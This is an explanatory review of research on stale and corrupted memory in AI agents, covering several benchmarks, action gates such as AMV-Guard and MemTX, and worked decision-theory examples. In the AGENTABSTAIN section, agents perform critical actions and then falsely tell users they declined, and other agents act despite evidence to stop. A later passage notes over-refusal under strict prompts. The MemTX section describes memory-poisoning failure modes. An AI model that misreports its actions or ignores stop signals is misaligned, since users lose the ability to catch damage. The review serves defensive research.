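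LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems tested, often found the old record when new evidence came in, but marked only 3.3% of those old records as needing an update. Both versions therefore stayed in the store. On the acting questions, LightMem retrieved the new evidence 67.8% of the time, but the answer was still wrong in 78.6% of those cases.

In one case, a user had moved from Seattle to Austin. The system said so when asked directly, but when asked for local resources in Seattle, it gave advice about Seattle. In that search, the old record came first and the best record about Austin came tenth.

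Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, offer another reason for the failures, which is that an answer can depend on an old fact without stating it. A list of weekend ideas may assume that the user lives in Seattle without stating it, so a check of the list's explicit claims finds nothing wrong. When they asked GPT-5.5 to look for stale assumptions in draft answers, it found 88% of them in answers to the noticing questions but only 38% in answers to the acting questions.

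Their solution works in the other direction. It first lists the facts about the user that have changed, then checks whether the draft fits each new value and rewrites the draft if it doesn't. This raised Claude Sonnet 5's score on all 400 STALE scenarios from 39.5% to 73.6%. It also rewrote 80% of answers in cases without a conflict, mostly to add a question for the user. A version that only made repairs rewrote 3% of those answers and scored 72.3%.

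These scores can't be compared directly with those in the table, because Sun and He used a different judge and gave the model selected excerpts instead of the full history. None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026, so the 55.2% figure, which comes from early 2026 models, may understate what current ones can do.

### Revising records when news arrives

Chao and colleagues' prototype, CUPMEM, tries to settle conflicts before anyone asks a question. When a new session ends, it extracts facts about the user's current situation and collects older records that these facts might invalidate. It gathers records about the same attribute, records from other areas of life that the change could affect, and a few more from a wider search. For example, it files the broken leg under health and also searches transport, where the cycling record is.

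A language model then decides whether each older record still holds, needs a new value or is stale. If the old value is no longer safe to use but the new one is unclear, CUPMEM marks the current value as unknown. It keeps stale records as history but doesn't use them as current facts. When a question assumes something stale, CUPMEM blocks the assumption and answers from the records that are still valid.

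With the same model, GPT-4o-mini, this raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Scores for acting remained low, at 32% and 43%. This may be partly because GPT-4o-mini, the answering model, is small and old. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, retested CUPMEM with a newer Qwen model on 60 propagated conflicts that they had adapted to a team setting. It acted correctly in 75% of them.

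In the retest, CUPMEM used about two million tokens per scenario, roughly nine times as many as simpler memory methods. TRACE, which checks an agent's old records when the agent rejoins a team after an absence, used a quarter as many tokens as CUPMEM but scored 58.9% overall, compared with CUPMEM's 80.6%. CUPMEM also relies on a fixed list of the kinds of facts that can change. That list covers a person's daily life, so a refund agent would need a new one for orders, payments and shop policies.

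### What makes a stale note convincing

Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, studied which features of a stale note lead a model to follow it. They mainly tested four versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The models read fixed text and had no live tools. Where a scenario included a calendar tool, for example, its result was a dated line in the prompt, and the model couldn't query the calendar again.

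The test has two suites of 150 scenarios each. In the Benefit suite, only the model's memory contains the answer. In the Safety suite, the prompt always includes the correct current value. For example, the calendar lists a meeting in Room B while a stored note lists it in Room A. In both suites, the model picks one of three actions, and "reliance" is the share of cases in which it picks the stale one.

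When only the stale memory was available, reliance on it was 0.92 for the smallest model and 0.99 to 1.00 for the others. The models had no evidence that the memory was out of date, so following it was the sensible choice. But the result shows that a model won't detect a stale memory from the memory alone.

The Safety suite is a better test of misplaced trust. Without any memory, the models chose correctly at least 98% of the time. A plain stale note misled the smallest model in 19% of cases but almost never misled the three larger ones. The researchers then made the note more convincing in steps, for instance by giving it a more recent date. The largest model followed the final version every time, and the smallest followed it in 63% of cases.

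To separate the causes, Hu and Ramachandran tested all 16 combinations of four features of the note. Each figure below is the average change in reliance when a feature was present, across all settings of the other three.

| Change to the stale note | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label marking it as notes | +0.23 | +0.39 | +0.30 | +0.32 |
| Date newer than the current value's | +0.26 | +0.15 | +0.52 | +0.56 |
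| More official source | +0.13 | +0.11 | +0.12 | +0.14 |
| Placed first instead of last | +0.22 | −0.01 | −0.14 | −0.11 |

The date had by far the largest effect on the two larger models, probably because they are better at using dates. Preferring the newer of two entries is usually right and fails only when the date is misleading. In a separate check, the larger models read the dates correctly. Their reliance on the stale note jumped as soon as it was dated one day later than the current entry, and a bigger gap made little further difference. Hu and Ramachandran consider greater skill with dates a plausible but unproven explanation, because the models also differ in their training. Dates had a similar effect on two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

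A stale note can get a newer date by accident. In the story of order 841, the overnight job condensed an old lookup into a new customer profile. If the system dates the profile by when the job wrote it, the old fact looks new. Storing the date of the original lookup would avoid this. Keeping the label would too, and doing so removed the jump in the experiment.

Hu and Ramachandran also tested two remedies. Adding the source and date to each entry raised the largest model's accuracy from 41% to 95%, but the 1.7-billion-parameter model's only from 43% to 72%. Removing the stale entry beforehand gave all four models 95% to 100% accuracy. Metadata helped less because the stale value was still there, and the model had to interpret the dates and sources to choose the correct one. However, the researchers knew which entry was stale. A real system has to work this out, as CUPMEM tries to do, and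 if it makes a mistake it will remove the correct value.

Models also follow wrong values that don't come from memory. When Hu and Ramachandran presented the same wrong value as a document instead of a memory, the three smaller models followed it more often.

### Stale facts in tasks with tools

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) presents MERIT, a benchmark in which agents use simulated tools for customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. In a typical support case, a customer and the agent agree on a partial refund in one session and change the amount in another. In a later session, the customer asks for the refund without repeating the amount. The agent succeeds only if it refunds the right amount.

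On tasks where facts had changed, agents that searched stored text by similarity succeeded 30% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and the domain. Agents succeeded 70% to 100% of the time with a store that overwrote old facts, and 80% to 100% with a summary that a model rewrote after every session. This agrees with Murshed's results, since an agent that sees both amounts may pick the wrong one. An agent based on GPT-4.1-mini used the latest value in only 30 of the 55 cases where the search returned it.

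Mishra and Mishra also inserted stale records deliberately, but only in customer support. At an insertion rate of 30%, the higher of the two tested, a system that combined a fact store with similarity search had a success rate 25 percentage points lower. The fact store alone had a drop of 20 points, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence that inserting stale records harms tool-using agents therefore comes mainly from one memory design in one domain.

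The paper describes MERIT as measuring whether agents re-verify before acting, but it reports no rate and leaves that analysis to future work. The tasks would also be a poor test of re-verification, because Mishra and Mishra designed them so that no tool could supply the remembered fact.

Claude Opus 4.8 did show some caution in a small extra test. It quoted the remembered refund amounts correctly but sometimes asked for a supervisor's confirmation instead of paying, because the only evidence for the amounts was its own earlier messages repeating what the customer had said. MERIT counted these cases as failures, although many companies would want an agent to do this. Claude Sonnet 5 completed every such task when it had the full history.

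*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence on re-verification. Its simulated agents publish software and other items, and can check each one first. In one case, a library passes its check, and the agent stores the result. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that a security key has been revoked. The library depends on a model signed with that key, so it would now fail the check, but the user names only the key. When the user later asks the agent to publish the library, the agent finds the old "passed" record and publishes it.

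The agents had instructions to make few checks. When their memory stored facts separately, they published 62% of the items that had become invalid because of something those items depended on. The rate varied widely between memory systems. Agents using A-Mem and Graphiti made more than 0.8 checks per item and published about 9% of the invalid items. Agents using Mem0 made about 0.5 checks per item and published 42%.

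The researchers' own system, Tether, stores each result with the exact items it depends on. If one of those items fails, the agent sees the result as unsettled and checks it again. This cut the rate to 0.3%, with 37% fewer checks than verifying everything. The rate rose to between 9% and 22% when users mentioned a dependency in a different session from the check.

### The case against deleting everything

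An agent without memory can't act on stale memories, but it also can't do work that depends on earlier sessions. In MERIT's main tests, agents without memory completed none of the tasks that needed an earlier fact. With memory, they completed at least 55% of the simplest of these tasks. StateWise showed the same trade-off for a single record. Removing it prevented most unsafe actions but restored few correct ones.

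How much memory helps depends largely on whether the agent can find the current fact elsewhere. In the Safety suite of *The Memory Trust Gap*, the prompt already contained the answer, so memory could add almost nothing except errors. Xiong and colleagues found that when updates stated the new facts outright, agents that returned to a team with an empty memory had the highest overall accuracy of six methods, at about 72%. The same approach scored only 9% to 16% on STALE's propagated conflicts.

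Memory can also help an agent avoid outdated actions. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) counted how often agents used commands that had stopped working after the rules changed. Persistent memory reduced these uses from 3.67 to 2.05 per task for Qwen 3.6 27B and from 0.93 to 0.44 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but increased them from 2.38 to 2.76 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Deleting records only after something has gone wrong is less drastic, but it also has drawbacks. In the software-publishing test, discarding every stored result after any failure was as safe as Tether but needed 32% more checks. For order 841, the agent can look up eligibility again in seconds, but a partial refund agreed in conversation may be recorded nowhere else. If the agent deleted that record, it would have to ask the customer how much the shop had promised.

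## Choosing to act, to check a memory first, or to decline

An agent that can't fully trust a record can check it against its source before acting, rather than simply using or deleting it. If no check settles the matter, the agent can decline to act. Checks take time and money, and an agent with hundreds of records can check only a few before each action, so it matters a lot which ones it picks.

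### Where agents spend their checks

In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested which records agents check when nobody guides them. The agent works for a fictional software company and inherits six one-line memories from earlier sessions. According to one, promotional pricing brought in 31% more accounts, but renewals fell by 12 points, so the company should not use such pricing again. Each memory links to the archived record behind it.

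On day 76 of the scenario, a competitor is winning over customers with low prices. The agent names up to two memories whose sources it wants to see, along with the action it intends to take. On day 79, the competitor cuts its prices again, which makes a discount tempting. The agent must then choose one of five actions with no further checks.

In the main version of the test, the warning about discounts is out of date because nobody updated the memory after a re-analysis on day 68. The re-analysis traced the fall in renewals to an error in the original study, withdrew the warning and approved discounts as a response to price competition. An agent that asks for the memory's source receives both the old and new records, so a single check reveals the correction.

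Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI used both checks every time, but they looked up the source of the warning in only 20.1% of runs. Checking two memories at random would have found it in 33.3%. When the warning was out of date, the agents followed it in 77.3% of runs. The rate was 74.7% both in a repeat with new wording and in a second scenario about choosing a supplier.

For example, in one run Claude Haiku 4.5 planned to raise customer activity with messages inside the product, and it asked for the sources of two memories that supported this plan. It also cited the fall in renewals as a reason to avoid discounts, but didn't ask for the source of that claim. In earlier work, Nakayashiki had found the same preference for memories that support an existing plan. Neither the transcript nor the experiment establishes why agents choose this way.

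The agents had little trouble using the correction once they saw it. In the 32 runs where they looked up the source of the outdated warning, they always made the decision the current record supported. In the other 118 runs, they made that decision only twice. Nakayashiki then replaced one of the agent's two checks with a lookup of the pricing memory. The number of decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 of 150. When the warning was still valid, the forced lookup made almost no difference, because 149 of 150 decisions were already right without it.

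To test whether any unrequested record makes agents more careful, whatever it contains, Nakayashiki repeated the experiment with a control in which agents first received a randomly chosen record instead of the right one. They made 35 correct decisions out of 150, compared with 24 when they chose both checks themselves and 145 when they received the right record. Ten further models improved from 92 to 247 correct decisions out of 250, but differed greatly in how much help they needed. Grok 4.6 missed the source in 12% of runs, while gpt-oss-120b and Hunyuan HY3 always missed it.

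A company couldn't deploy the forced lookup, because using it requires knowing in advance which memory matters. Nakayashiki knew which one mattered because the experiment had made it stale. A system that knew this could correct the memory instead. The forced lookup is a diagnostic that measures how many wrong decisions an agent could avoid by choosing its checks better, without making more of them.

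These wrong decisions were also missed opportunities rather than harmful actions, because the agent avoided a discount that the company had approved. Another version of the test is closer to a wrongful refund. In that version, the memory left out a warning that was still in the source and still in force. Agents chose the forbidden discount in 32 of 150 runs, and in none when they were given the source. They had looked up the source in about two thirds of runs, far more often than when the memory stated the warning. Agents may treat a memory that includes its own warning as settled, and so check it less often.

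### More checks or better ones

The problem mostly disappeared when agents had more checks available. The table shows how often agents looked up the source of the pricing warning, how often a random choice would have found it, and how much forcing them to look it up improved decisions when the warning was out of date.

| Checks allowed, out of six memories | Agents looked up the source | Random choice | Gain from the forced lookup |
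|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% | not tested |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% | 76.7 points |
| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% | 54.0 points |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% | 10.7 points |

So agents do check the warning, but they rank it low and reach it only after checking other memories. An agent with a large store could still miss it, because it could never check two thirds of its records before each action. The experiment always used six memories, so it doesn't show how agents rank hundreds.

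Dates did not help agents decide when to check a memory. In Hu and Ramachandran's experiments, models were much more likely to trust a note if it had a newer date. Nakayashiki showed agents the date of the latest source record for each of six memories, which revealed that three had newer records. The share of runs in which agents looked up the outdated warning fell from 19.3% to 15.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. A newer date shows that something has changed, but not whether the change matters for the decision.

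Agents did much better when one sentence in the prompt asked them to prefer memories that state a limit on one of the actions under consideration. Nakayashiki tested this sentence in a modified store where three of the six memories contained constraints, one of them out of date. With two checks, agents looked up the outdated constraint in 99.7% of runs, compared with 10.0% without the sentence. Correct decisions rose from 16 of 150 to all 150, as good as the forced lookup.

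With a single check, agents given this rule looked up the outdated constraint in 43.7% of runs, not much better than the 33% expected from picking one of the three constraints at random. Individual models ranged from 12% to 96%. A similar sentence that favoured the oldest memories had no effect, so the rule's content does matter. But the rule directs agents to constraints in general, so they still have to guess which one is stale. With two checks, they nearly always picked the same two of the three, and the outdated one was among them. The rule would narrow the search much less in a store with fifty prohibitions.

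The outdated constraint also happened to concern the most tempting action. For order 841, the dangerous record is a permission, "refund due on 841", so a rule about limits would not lead the agent to check it. A refund agent would need a rule covering any record that allows or forbids the payment.

### Acting first and declining afterwards

A check helps only if the agent will stop when the result is bad. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents decline when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The tasks in each pair are nearly identical, but the agent should carry out one and decline the other. The difference might be a missing detail, a broken tool or conflicting evidence. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

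Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of 17 models, passing 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. These models date from May 2026 or earlier, so current ones may do better. In most model families, the ability to finish tasks and the ability to decline them did not improve together.

When agents should have declined, they did so properly in 59.9% of runs. In another 17.8% they held back but didn't tell the user, and in 19.7% they went ahead without objecting. In the remaining 2.6%, or 115 runs, the agent carried out a critical action and then told the user that it had declined. On tasks that asked for a change, GPT-5.1 did this in 10.1% of runs and GPT-5.2 in 8.6%. This is the most deceptive outcome because the user has no reason to look for damage. If an agent pays the refund on order 841 and reports that it refused, nobody will try to stop the payment while it's pending.

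Taking steps in the wrong order can cause similar problems. In one task, agents had to cancel a flight and rebook it, but the instructions for the new booking were contradictory. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction, which left the traveller without a seat. In another task, the user asked agents to transfer $5 million from a personal bank account. Three models tried, and the transfer failed only because the simulated account held less than $5,000.

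Liu and colleagues started every run without any history, so they didn't test stored memories. Their results still matter for an agent that has checked a memory, because many of the agents went ahead after seeing a reason to stop. In some tasks, only a tool's result revealed the problem, and in 74% of the failures on these tasks the agent had already received that result. In one task, the agent was told to cancel a trip only if a check of the traveller succeeded, but the tool for that check was broken. GPT-5 refused to cancel after trying the tool four times, while GPT-5.5 cancelled the trip after five attempts that all returned errors.

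By contrast, agents nearly always followed the correction in the pricing scenario, where a clear record approved the tempting action. Agents may disregard evidence more readily when it blocks the requested action, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to confirm this.

The stakes also made little difference to how often the agents refused. They refused in 63.0% of tasks that would change something and 62.0% of tasks that only required providing information. A person would usually be more careful about sending money than about writing a summary.

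Prompts can make agents more cautious in general. With a strict instruction to check each request and refuse if anything was wrong, Gemini 3 Flash improved from 40.1% to 62.9% of pairs, and DeepSeek V4 Pro from 36.9% to 58.2%. But Claude Opus 4.7, which was already cautious, fell from 59.1% to 51.2% because it began to refuse tasks it should have done. A general instruction like this can't set the right level of caution for each action. One alternative is an action gate, a check outside the model that blocks a tool call until stated conditions hold. The gate needs a rule for how much to check each action.

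### One address, two parcels

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, argue that such a rule must consider the action as well as the memory. In their example, an agent has a shipping address that the user gave it sixty days ago. Nothing contradicts the address, and the record has a confidence of 0.72. If the agent is sending routine printed documents, it should use the address without checking, because a check would be more trouble than a lost parcel. If it is sending a valuable item, it should confirm the address first, and decline to ship if it can't.

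The record is identical in both cases, so a score based only on its age, source and confidence would lead to the same decision for both parcels, which would be wrong for one of them. Wang and colleagues call deciding what to check for a given action "action-conditioned memory verification".

They also separate three groups of memories, each contained in the one before. A relevant memory is related to the task, an action-supporting memory is one the action relies on, and a critical memory is one where an error would change the loss from carrying out the action. Critical memories are similar to the decision-critical records in StateWise, but not the same. Suppose the stored address has the wrong flat number, but the building has a shared mailroom. Correcting the number would change the shipping request, so the record is decision-critical. But the parcel arrives either way, so the error doesn't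 change the loss and the record isn't a critical memory. A search of the memory store returns the relevant memories, but the agent should use its checks on the critical ones.

### When a check is worth its cost

A few numbers are enough to work out the decision. Let *p* be the chance that the stored address is wrong, and let *θ* be the loss if the agent ships to a wrong address. Declining causes a loss of *κ*, for example because a customer has to wait. Checking causes a loss of *c* and gives the right answer with probability *r*, whether the address is right or wrong. Shipping to a correct address causes no loss.

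Suppose *p* = 0.3, *r* = 0.9, *c* = 0.1 and *κ* = 1, so that losses are measured in units of the loss from declining. If the agent ships immediately, its expected loss is *pθ* = 0.3*θ*.

Now suppose the agent checks the address first. The check confirms the address if the address is right and the check is correct (0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63), or if the address is wrong and the check is mistaken (0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03), so the probability of a confirmation is 0.66. After a confirmation, the chance that the address is wrong is 0.03 / 0.66, or about 4.5%. The check contradicts the address in the other 34% of cases, and the chance that the address is wrong is then (0.3 × 0.9) / 0.34, or about 79%.

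If the agent ships regardless of the result, the check doesn't help. Its average chance of using a wrong address is 0.66 × 0.045 + 0.34 × 0.79, which rounds to 0.3, the same as before the check. The expected loss from a wrong address is still 0.3*θ*, and the check adds 0.1. In general, looking something up doesn't change the facts, so the average risk across all possible results equals the original risk. A check can reduce the expected loss only if at least one possible result would change what the agent does.

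This is a standard result in decision theory, which Wang and colleagues credit to Ronald Howard's 1966 work on the value of information. It implies that a gate would never check anything if it scored each check by how much it is expected to reduce the risk of the proposed action, minus the cost of the check, and ran only the checks with a positive score. With the action held fixed, the expected reduction is zero, so the score is always minus the cost.

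The right comparison lets the agent choose again after each result. Write *π* for the chance of a confirmation, *p⁺* for the chance of error after a confirmation, and *p⁻* for the chance of error after a contradiction. The expected loss from checking first is then:

*c* + *π* · min(*θp⁺*, *κ*) + (1 − *π*) · min(*θp⁻*, *κ*)

Each "min" stands for the agent's choice between shipping and declining once it knows the result. The table compares the options for three sizes of loss.

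| Loss if the address is wrong | Ship at once | Check first | Decline | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.00 | ship |
| 10 | 3.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 | check |
| 30 | 9.00 | 1.10 | 1.00 | decline |

With a loss of 1, shipping has an expected loss of only 0.79 even after a contradiction, which is less than the loss from declining. The agent would ship either way, so it should skip the check. With a loss of 10, it ships after a confirmation and declines after a contradiction, and the check saves several times more expected loss than it adds. With a loss of 30, the 4.5% risk that remains after a confirmation gives shipping an expected loss of about 1.36, which is more than the loss from declining. The agent would decline whatever the check showed, so it should decline without checking.

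Checking first has an expected loss of 0.44 + 0.03*θ*, made up of 0.1 for the check, 0.34 for declining after a contradiction, and 0.03*θ* for cases where the check confirms a wrong address. The expected loss is 0.3*θ* for shipping at once and 1 for declining. To minimize expected loss, the agent should ship at once when *θ* is below about 1.63, check first when it is between about 1.63 and 18.7, and decline when it is higher.

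When the stakes are highest, the agent should decline without checking, because this check is wrong one time in ten. If its reliability rose from 0.9 to 0.99, the upper threshold would rise from 18.7 to about 199. A perfect check would remove the upper threshold, as long as it cost less than 0.7, which is the chance that the address is right times the cost of declining. For very valuable parcels, a company might therefore gain more from a better check, such as a phone call to the customer, than from any change to the agent's memory.

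Irreversibility affects this calculation only through *θ*. If the sender can recall a parcel cheaply, a wrong address costs less, and the agent can ship with less certainty. The calculation also assumes that nothing changes between the check and the shipment.

### A gate that weighs each check

Wang and colleagues built this reasoning into AMV-Guard, a gate between the model that proposes an action and the software that carries it out. The gate lets through actions that only read information. For any other action, it first lists the premises, the facts that must hold for the action to be right. Sending a text message, for example, may depend on a stored phone number and on a note that mobile service is switched on. A language model proposes some of the premises, and fixed rules about each tool supply others.

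Next, the gate estimates the chance that each premise is wrong. It uses features of the record, such as its age, its source and any conflicting records, and adjusts the estimates to match error rates in training data. It then uses these chances and the losses that errors would cause to calculate the value of each available check. If any check is worth running, the gate runs the most valuable one, updates its estimates and calculates again. Otherwise it allows or declines the action. If a check shows that a premise is very probably wrong, the gate sends the evidence back to the agent, which can propose another action.

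The gate needed the adjusted estimates to work. When it used the raw confidence values instead, it ran no checks and let through harmful actions in 65.83% of cases. In the parcel example, an overconfident agent that put the chance of a wrong address at 5% when it was really 30% would ship without checking as long as the loss from a wrong address was below about 5.3. If that loss were 4, shipping without a check would have a true expected loss of 1.2, compared with 0.56 if the agent checked first.

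Some checks are valuable only in combination. If the phone number and the mobile service are both in doubt, confirming one of them may still leave the message too risky to send. Neither check seems worthwhile on its own, so the gate declines. AMV-Guard therefore looks two steps ahead when no single check has a positive value. In a test on development data, this raised the share of safe actions it allowed from 17.0% to 100%. It allowed no harmful actions with or without the second step.

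### Results on two sets of simulated tools

The main test used ToolSandbox, a simulated environment where an agent sends messages and changes settings such as Wi-Fi. The agent first built a memory from its observations. Wang and colleagues then often changed the environment without telling the agent, and recorded the first state-changing action it proposed. They ran 640 cases three times, with different random results from the checks each time. The gate's own scores exclude 40 cases where the agent had misunderstood the task or chosen the wrong kind of action.

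AppWorld, the second environment, simulates everyday apps and was used to test whether the method works outside the first. The test used 100 tasks, each run once with correct memory and once with stale memory. In the table, "static" is a version of the gate that has the same information but chooses its checks in advance and doesn't revise them after each result. Coverage is the share of cases in which an action approved by the gate was carried out, including actions the agent proposed after feedback. Each cell gives the ToolSandbox figure first, then the AppWorld figure.

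| Method | Harmful actions let through | Average cost of checks | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 66.67% / 18.95% | 0 / 0 | 100% / 100% |
| Always check | 23.67% / 6.32% | 1.976 / 5.600 | 62.67% / 37.37% |
| Static | 0% / 8.42% | 1.843 / 2.655 | 38.83% / 59.47% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% / 7.89% | 1.219 / 2.090 | 44.17% / 57.37% |

On ToolSandbox, AMV-Guard allowed no harmful actions and spent 33.9% less on checks than the static version. Both versions were equally safe, so the safety came from what they share, the error estimates and the refusal to act when the remaining risk is too high. The saving came from choosing each check based on the last result. The method that always checks lacks that final refusal, so it usually acts once it runs out of useful checks, even if the checks were unreliable.

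Coverage was only 44.17%, but two thirds of the actions that agents first proposed in this test were harmful, and AMV-Guard let through every safe one. In another 31.83% of cases, the agent finished after feedback without needing an approved action, and the gate declined in the remaining 24.00%. Real memory stores presumably contain far fewer errors, so the savings there could be quite different.

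The gate also can't catch every kind of mistake. Across all 640 cases, including the 40 in which the agent had gone wrong from the start, 7.03% ended in harm. When the agent ran on two other models, the gate again let through no harmful actions and cut the cost of checks by 42.3% and 58.9%. But with one of them, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it completed fewer tasks than the static version, 70.16% compared with 74.79%.

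The results on AppWorld were weaker. AMV-Guard let through harmful actions in 7.89% of cases, less than half the rate with no gate. It did 21.3% less checking than the static version, but with so few tasks, the small difference in harm between the two versions could easily be chance. It also blocked more safe actions, letting only 70.53% go ahead, and the agent completed 28.0% of its tasks, compared with 35.5% when it always acted.

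The AppWorld test covered only part of the gate. Wang and colleagues treated everything an action depended on as one premise with one check, so the gate didn't have to find the premises or choose between checks. The results therefore support the rule for when to stop checking, but don't show that the whole system would work with unfamiliar tools.

### Missing premises and losses set by hand

With familiar tools, AMV-Guard found every critical premise and let through no harmful actions. In a separate test with tools from an unfamiliar field, it found 92.45% of critical premises, and harmful actions rose to 15.19%. Missing a small share of the premises undid much of the protection because the gate can't check a fact that isn't on its list.

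The fixed rules about tools found every critical premise in the familiar setting, but only 12.58% with unfamiliar tools and none when the information came as ordinary prose. In the last two settings, the gate depended almost entirely on a language model to identify what might go wrong. If the model listed the eligibility record and the customer's account for order 841 but left out the possibility that another team may already have paid the refund, even a perfect check of the two listed premises would not prevent a double payment.

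The losses are just as important. In ToolSandbox, Wang and colleagues could use training data to estimate the weights of errors such as messaging the wrong person, because the simulator measures their effects. Most companies can't measure these effects, so someone has to decide how bad a wrong refund or a leaked address is compared with a delay. Suppose shipping to a wrong address is 15 times as bad as declining, but someone enters 1.5. The agent will ship without checking, at a true expected loss of 4.5 instead of 0.89, and nothing in its records will look wrong.

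One experiment held the action and the memory fixed and changed only the size of the loss. AMV-Guard ran checks in none of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium-loss cases and 62.8% of the high-loss cases. In the high-loss cases it let through no harmful actions, while a version that ignored the size of the loss let them through 64.2% of the time. Wang and colleagues emphasise this result, but in the medium-loss cases AMV-Guard itself let harmful actions through 64.2% of the time.

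The losses also depend on whose interests they include. If a shop considers only its own money, it will set a high loss for a wrong refund and a low loss for declining, and the gate will then decline refunds that customers are owed. Wang and colleagues recommend documenting and auditing hand-set losses, and reporting how often the gate acts alongside how often it causes harm. Their simulators don't measure damage to a company's reputation, harm that appears later or effects on other people, so a low rate of harm in these tests doesn't rule them out.

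## The difference between recording a fact and being allowed to act on it

AMV-Guard estimates how likely a memory is to be wrong and decides whether checking it is worthwhile. MemTX, the protocol behind the example of order 841, instead gives every record in the store a status and makes irreversible actions depend on those statuses. Li and colleagues write that "a memory write is not a belief commit". An agent can record that order 841 is eligible as soon as it sees the lookup result, but that record alone shouldn't entitle any agent to pay.

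Li and colleagues argue that a memory system needs a separate step between recording a note and acting on it, and that it must keep protecting actions after it has accepted a write. Their argument starts from shared memory, where one agent's note becomes another agent's premise and eventually leads to a tool call. Most memory systems let agents use a note as soon as the system accepts it. At that point the note may be a half-finished draft, a copy of a tool's mistake or an old value that arrived late. The evidence against it may come only after a refund based on it has settled.

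This conclusion also assumes that something useful happens during the extra step, since waiting alone doesn't correct a wrong record. If the agent can look up the order again before paying, the record's status matters little. It matters more when no lookup can settle the question, or when another agent is halfway through a change that no tool result shows yet.

### Six kinds of corruption

Li and colleagues built MemTX around six families of failure:

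- **Tool-result pollution:** a tool returns a wrong value and the agent stores it.
- **Stale late writes:** an outdated "eligible" arrives after a supervisor's correction and overwrites it.
- **Dirty reads:** one agent acts on another agent's draft.
- **Semantic conflict:** two sources make incompatible claims about the same fact.
- **Permission laundering:** an agent copies private information into a record that more people can read, such as a fraud team's note that ends up in a shared customer profile.
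- **Cascading-rollback failures:** someone withdraws a record, but the summaries and actions built on it remain.

This list omits the simplest kind of stale record, one that becomes outdated just because time passes. If the return period for order 841 ends and nobody writes anything to memory, there is no late write, conflict or draft to detect. MemTX can catch this only by checking the validity period stored with each record. The tests provide little evidence about how well this check works, because removing it changed no result when the researchers replayed their test cases from a fixed script, without a language model.

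### States, read levels and risk tiers

A record in MemTX is always in one of eight states. The first five form a path towards action, and the other three are for records that have left it.

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Raw | the starting point |
| Tentative | a draft inside an open transaction |
| Validated | past the draft stage but not yet committed |
| Committed | accepted as a belief that others may rely on |
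| Action-safe | committed in a transaction of the highest risk tier |
| Quarantined | failed a check, but may be validated again |
| Superseded | replaced by a newer value |
| Revoked | withdrawn permanently |

An agent's read level determines which records it can see. The five levels are raw read, committed read, verified read, causally stable read and action-safe read. A raw read shows everything, including other agents' drafts, which the other four levels hide. A causally stable read also hides records whose sources face a pending withdrawal, and an action-safe read shows only action-safe records.

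The transaction's risk tier determines the read level. The tiers are low, medium, high and external-action, which is for tasks meant to have effects outside the system, such as refunds. The operator's software sets the tier, and the agent's tools have no setting for it, so a manipulated agent can't choose a lower one.

The tests support hiding drafts more than the finer distinctions. In scripted runs of the 90 main test cases, raw reads gave a success rate of 68.9% and about one dirty read per nine cases. All four stricter levels gave 80.0% and no dirty reads.

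### Order 841, from draft to refund

Suppose an agent opens a medium-risk transaction on 20 May. MemTX takes a snapshot of the records visible then. The agent looks up order 841 and stages a record that it is eligible for a refund until 31 May. The agent's confidence in the record is 0.8, and the lookup tool has an authority of 0.7, a weight for how trusted the source is. If the agent requests the refund now, the gate blocks it because the agent's own record is still tentative.

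The agent then asks to commit, which triggers four checks. The evidence check requires a confidence of at least 0.6 or a source authority of at least 0.9, and the record passes on confidence. The validity check requires the current date to fall within the record's validity period, which it does. The third check looks for rival claims about the same fact, and the fourth looks for pending withdrawals among the records this one was derived from. The record passes both and becomes committed, but not action-safe, because that requires an external-action transaction. Nothing is pending any more, so the refund goes through.

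If the agent tried to commit the same record on 2 June, the validity check would fail and MemTX would quarantine the record with a machine-readable reason. But if the agent committed the record in May and makes the refund call in June, the gate's conditions don't include checking the date again.

The gate also has a gap when a record fails. Li and colleagues write that the refund stays blocked until the belief commits or is aborted. An aborted or quarantined record is no longer a pending draft, so at medium risk it no longer blocks the refund. The agent could still request the refund using the lookup result in its conversation. MemTX intercepted every forbidden action in its main tests with language models, so this gap caused no failures there.

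*Structural Write-Path Control for Non-Formation in Agent Persistent Memory* (2026) treats controlling what an agent can act on as a separate problem from keeping bad records out of the store. In its controlled test, a commit gate kept all 150 attempted attacks out of persistent memory, but rejected material could still reach the agent's next turn. Linking the gate's decisions to what the agent sees reduced the leakage rate from 100% to 0%.

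### How much the evidence check is worth

The confidence score in the evidence check comes from whoever wrote the record, and such scores can be far off. In the AMV-Guard tests by Wang and colleagues, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was about 32 percentage points for raw scores and 8 after they adjusted the scores to match known error rates. A MemTX record with a confidence of 0.6 may therefore be right much less than 60% of the time.

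The authority rule has a different weakness. User input, system input and highly trusted tools have an authority of 0.9 or more, so their records pass the evidence check at any confidence. If the order system is one of these tools and returns a wrong value, that value also passes.

Li and colleagues describe the check as a lightweight first filter, and their results support this. In scripted runs, lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.3 changed no safety result. Removing the check altogether only increased the number of conflicts MemTX had to settle, from 117 to 130 on the main cases. Thresholds above 0.6 started to block legitimate work.

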